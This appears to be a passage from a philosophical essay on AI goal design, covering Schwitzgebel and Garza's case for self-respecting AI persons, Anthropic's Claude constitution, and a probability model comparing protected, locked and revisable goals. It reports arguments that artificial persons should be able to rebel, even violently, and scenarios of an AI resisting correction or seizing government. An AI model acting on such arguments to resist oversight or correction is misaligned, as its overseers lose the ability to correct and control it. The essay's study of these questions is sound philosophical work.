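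Schwitzgebel and Garza worry most about artificial servants who would cheerfully die for their owners' benefit. These would be very useful, and their cheerfulness would make it easy for the owners to believe they were doing nothing wrong. Someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter might approve of them, while someone who believes in individual rights would be appalled. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise designers to avoid anything that either of these widely held views would condemn as heinous, because nobody can be sure which is correct and not building such machines is unlikely to do terrible harm.

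The main example in Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) is Klara, the artificial companion who narrates a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. Klara has human-like intelligence and feelings. She is devoted to a girl called Josie, would gladly die for her, and ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks making her was an atrocity, though a pleasant one, because her makers left her unable to see that she matters as much as Josie does.

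Schwitzgebel defends the importance of self-respect by imagining someone who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and thinks they all deserve respect. The person then realises that one of them is himself. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves none. Schwitzgebel concedes that the argument will not persuade a classical utilitarian, who would probably consider a world full of delighted artificial slaves good.

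Petersen compares his servants to people who freely choose to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that those people had a childhood in which they could try out other values and reject the ones their parents preferred, and that an artificial person should have one too. Schwitzgebel also describes a real man who has cleared up after students in a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s. He likes the work and has never looked for promotion. Schwitzgebel thinks that the man keeps choosing the job because it suits him, and that he does not treat his own interests as less important than other people's.

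That example also helps Petersen. An artificial laundry worker could know its own worth, demand decent conditions, and resign if it did not get them, while loving laundry as much as ever. A rule requiring self-respect would forbid making Klara, but would not obviously forbid making this worker. The remaining dispute is whether designers may make the love of laundry so strong that a childhood spent exploring other values would almost never change it. Parents have some influence over what their children come to love, but no parent can choose a child's ruling passion and be nearly certain that it will last.

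The paperclip physicist has the opposite fault from Klara, since it does not serve human beings at all, but it has no more self-respect than she does. It values its own existence only as a means of making paperclips, and would melt itself down if that would produce more of them. Giving it a sense of its own worth would mean giving it a second final goal.

Schwitzgebel accepts that giving artificial people self-respect conflicts with making them safe. He wants them to be able to act against human interests, and even to rebel violently if people oppress them badly enough. Unlike Deutsch, he thinks a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could drive humans extinct. One way to avoid the conflict is not to create artificial people at all. He and Garza recommend against making AIs whose claim to human-like moral consideration is unclear. Otherwise a rescuer might have to choose between five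 humans and six robots in a burning building without knowing whether the robots could feel anything.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic tried to combine education with programming in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Most of the document explains what the company hopes Claude will value and why, and it invites Claude to disagree. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude may discuss an argument for crossing one of these limits, but is supposed to refuse even if it can't answer the argument. The company also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, though Claude may object openly.

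There is good reason to keep some limits in place whatever the argument for crossing them. If a caller asks a bank clerk to open the vault, the clerk should refuse however convincing the caller's story is, because a thief would also have prepared a convincing story. Similarly, someone with an ingenious argument for making nerve gas is much more likely to be dangerous than right. The clerk can still think about the story afterwards and tell his manager that the rule is bad.

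As far as thinking is concerned, this is compatible with Deutsch's requirement that the whole space of ideas be open. He would be less happy about the limits on what Claude may do, since they would still apply even if Claude found a good objection to them. Claude cannot retrain itself, so correcting a mistaken limit would be up to Anthropic, which can revise the document and train the model again. In practice, Claude's values are harder for Claude to change than for Anthropic, which is the reverse of how Omohundro's robot protects its goal.

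It is also uncertain how closely this kind of training resembles education. A child can reject a reason, but training could bring a model's answers closer to what the company wants without the model having found the reasons convincing. Yudkowsky might call the reasons another detached lever. They may still be useful if they help the model deal sensibly with unforeseen cases. For example, the reason for a rule against helping to make nerve gas also applies to a new weapon that the rule doesn't mention.

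Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has any moral status. If that uncertainty extends to whether Claude deserves as much consideration as a human being, Schwitzgebel and Garza would advise against making such a system. If Claude is only a tool, as Deutsch believes present AI systems are, Anthropic is free to set whatever limits it likes.

### If the first goal is wrong

Suppose that British engineers in 1800 had built an AGI whose final goal was to uphold the laws then in force, which allowed slavery in the colonies. If the machine protected its goal, it would have tried to prevent Parliament from abolishing slavery in 1833, and might have succeeded. If its goal was locked, it might have come to regret what it was doing and been unable to stop, though it could have asked somebody else to change the goal. If it could revise its goal when it found reasons to, it might have joined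 the abolitionists, or it might have decided that human laws were worthless and that it should govern the empire itself.

| First goal | Protected | Locked | Revisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The agent keeps it and defends it | The agent keeps it, even if it comes to want another | The agent may improve it or abandon it |
| Bad | The agent keeps it and resists correction | The agent keeps it, but may let others correct it | The agent may correct it or adopt a worse one |

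Which kind of goal is best depends partly on how likely the makers are to get the first goal right. Let g be the probability that the first goal is good, a the probability that a good goal is still good after the agent revises it, and b the probability that revising a bad goal produces a good one. A protected goal is good with probability g. After one revision, the probability is

g × a + (1 − g) × b.

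Suppose that a good goal stays good after a revision with probability a = 0.9, and a bad goal becomes good with probability b = 0.5. One revision then lowers the chance of a good goal from 95 to 88 per cent if the makers were 95 per cent likely to choose well, but raises it from 50 to 70 per cent if they were only 50 per cent likely to. If the agent keeps revising and a and b stay the same, the chance approaches b / (1 − a + b), or about 83 per cent, whatever goal the makers chose. They should therefore prefer a protected goal only if they are more than 83 per cent likely to choose a good one.

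These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula shows that the two sides disagree about b. Deutsch thinks criticism tends to improve people's objectives, so he would expect b to be high. A follower of Hume would say that a machine with only bad goals has nothing to correct them with, so b might be close to zero. If b is zero and a is less than one, repeated revision will eventually spoil any good goal.

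The formula also leaves out what the machine does before it revises its goal. A machine that takes fifty years to see its mistake could kill people in the first five. Revision is most useful when the machine is still too weak to do much damage, or is uncertain enough about its goal to avoid irreversible actions.

Totschnig concludes that revisable goals remove both the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of controlling the machine. He is more convincing about control. A machine that can reject a bad goal might still keep it, or replace it with one that is just as dangerous. Totschnig himself asks how confident people can be that the principles such a machine adopts will include respect for human beings, and he does not claim to know.

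Deutsch does not expect any mind to find all its own mistakes. He told Pinker that modern civilisation depends on what Popper called traditions of criticism, customs that let people challenge one another's ideas without destroying their society. If an AGI in such a society went badly wrong, other members could argue with it, outvote it or take it to court, provided they were strong enough that it could not ignore them. Deutsch expects human beings to keep up with AGIs. If they did not, an AGI with a mistaken goal would be like a ruler whom nobody could remove, and people would have to hope that it discovered the mistake itself.
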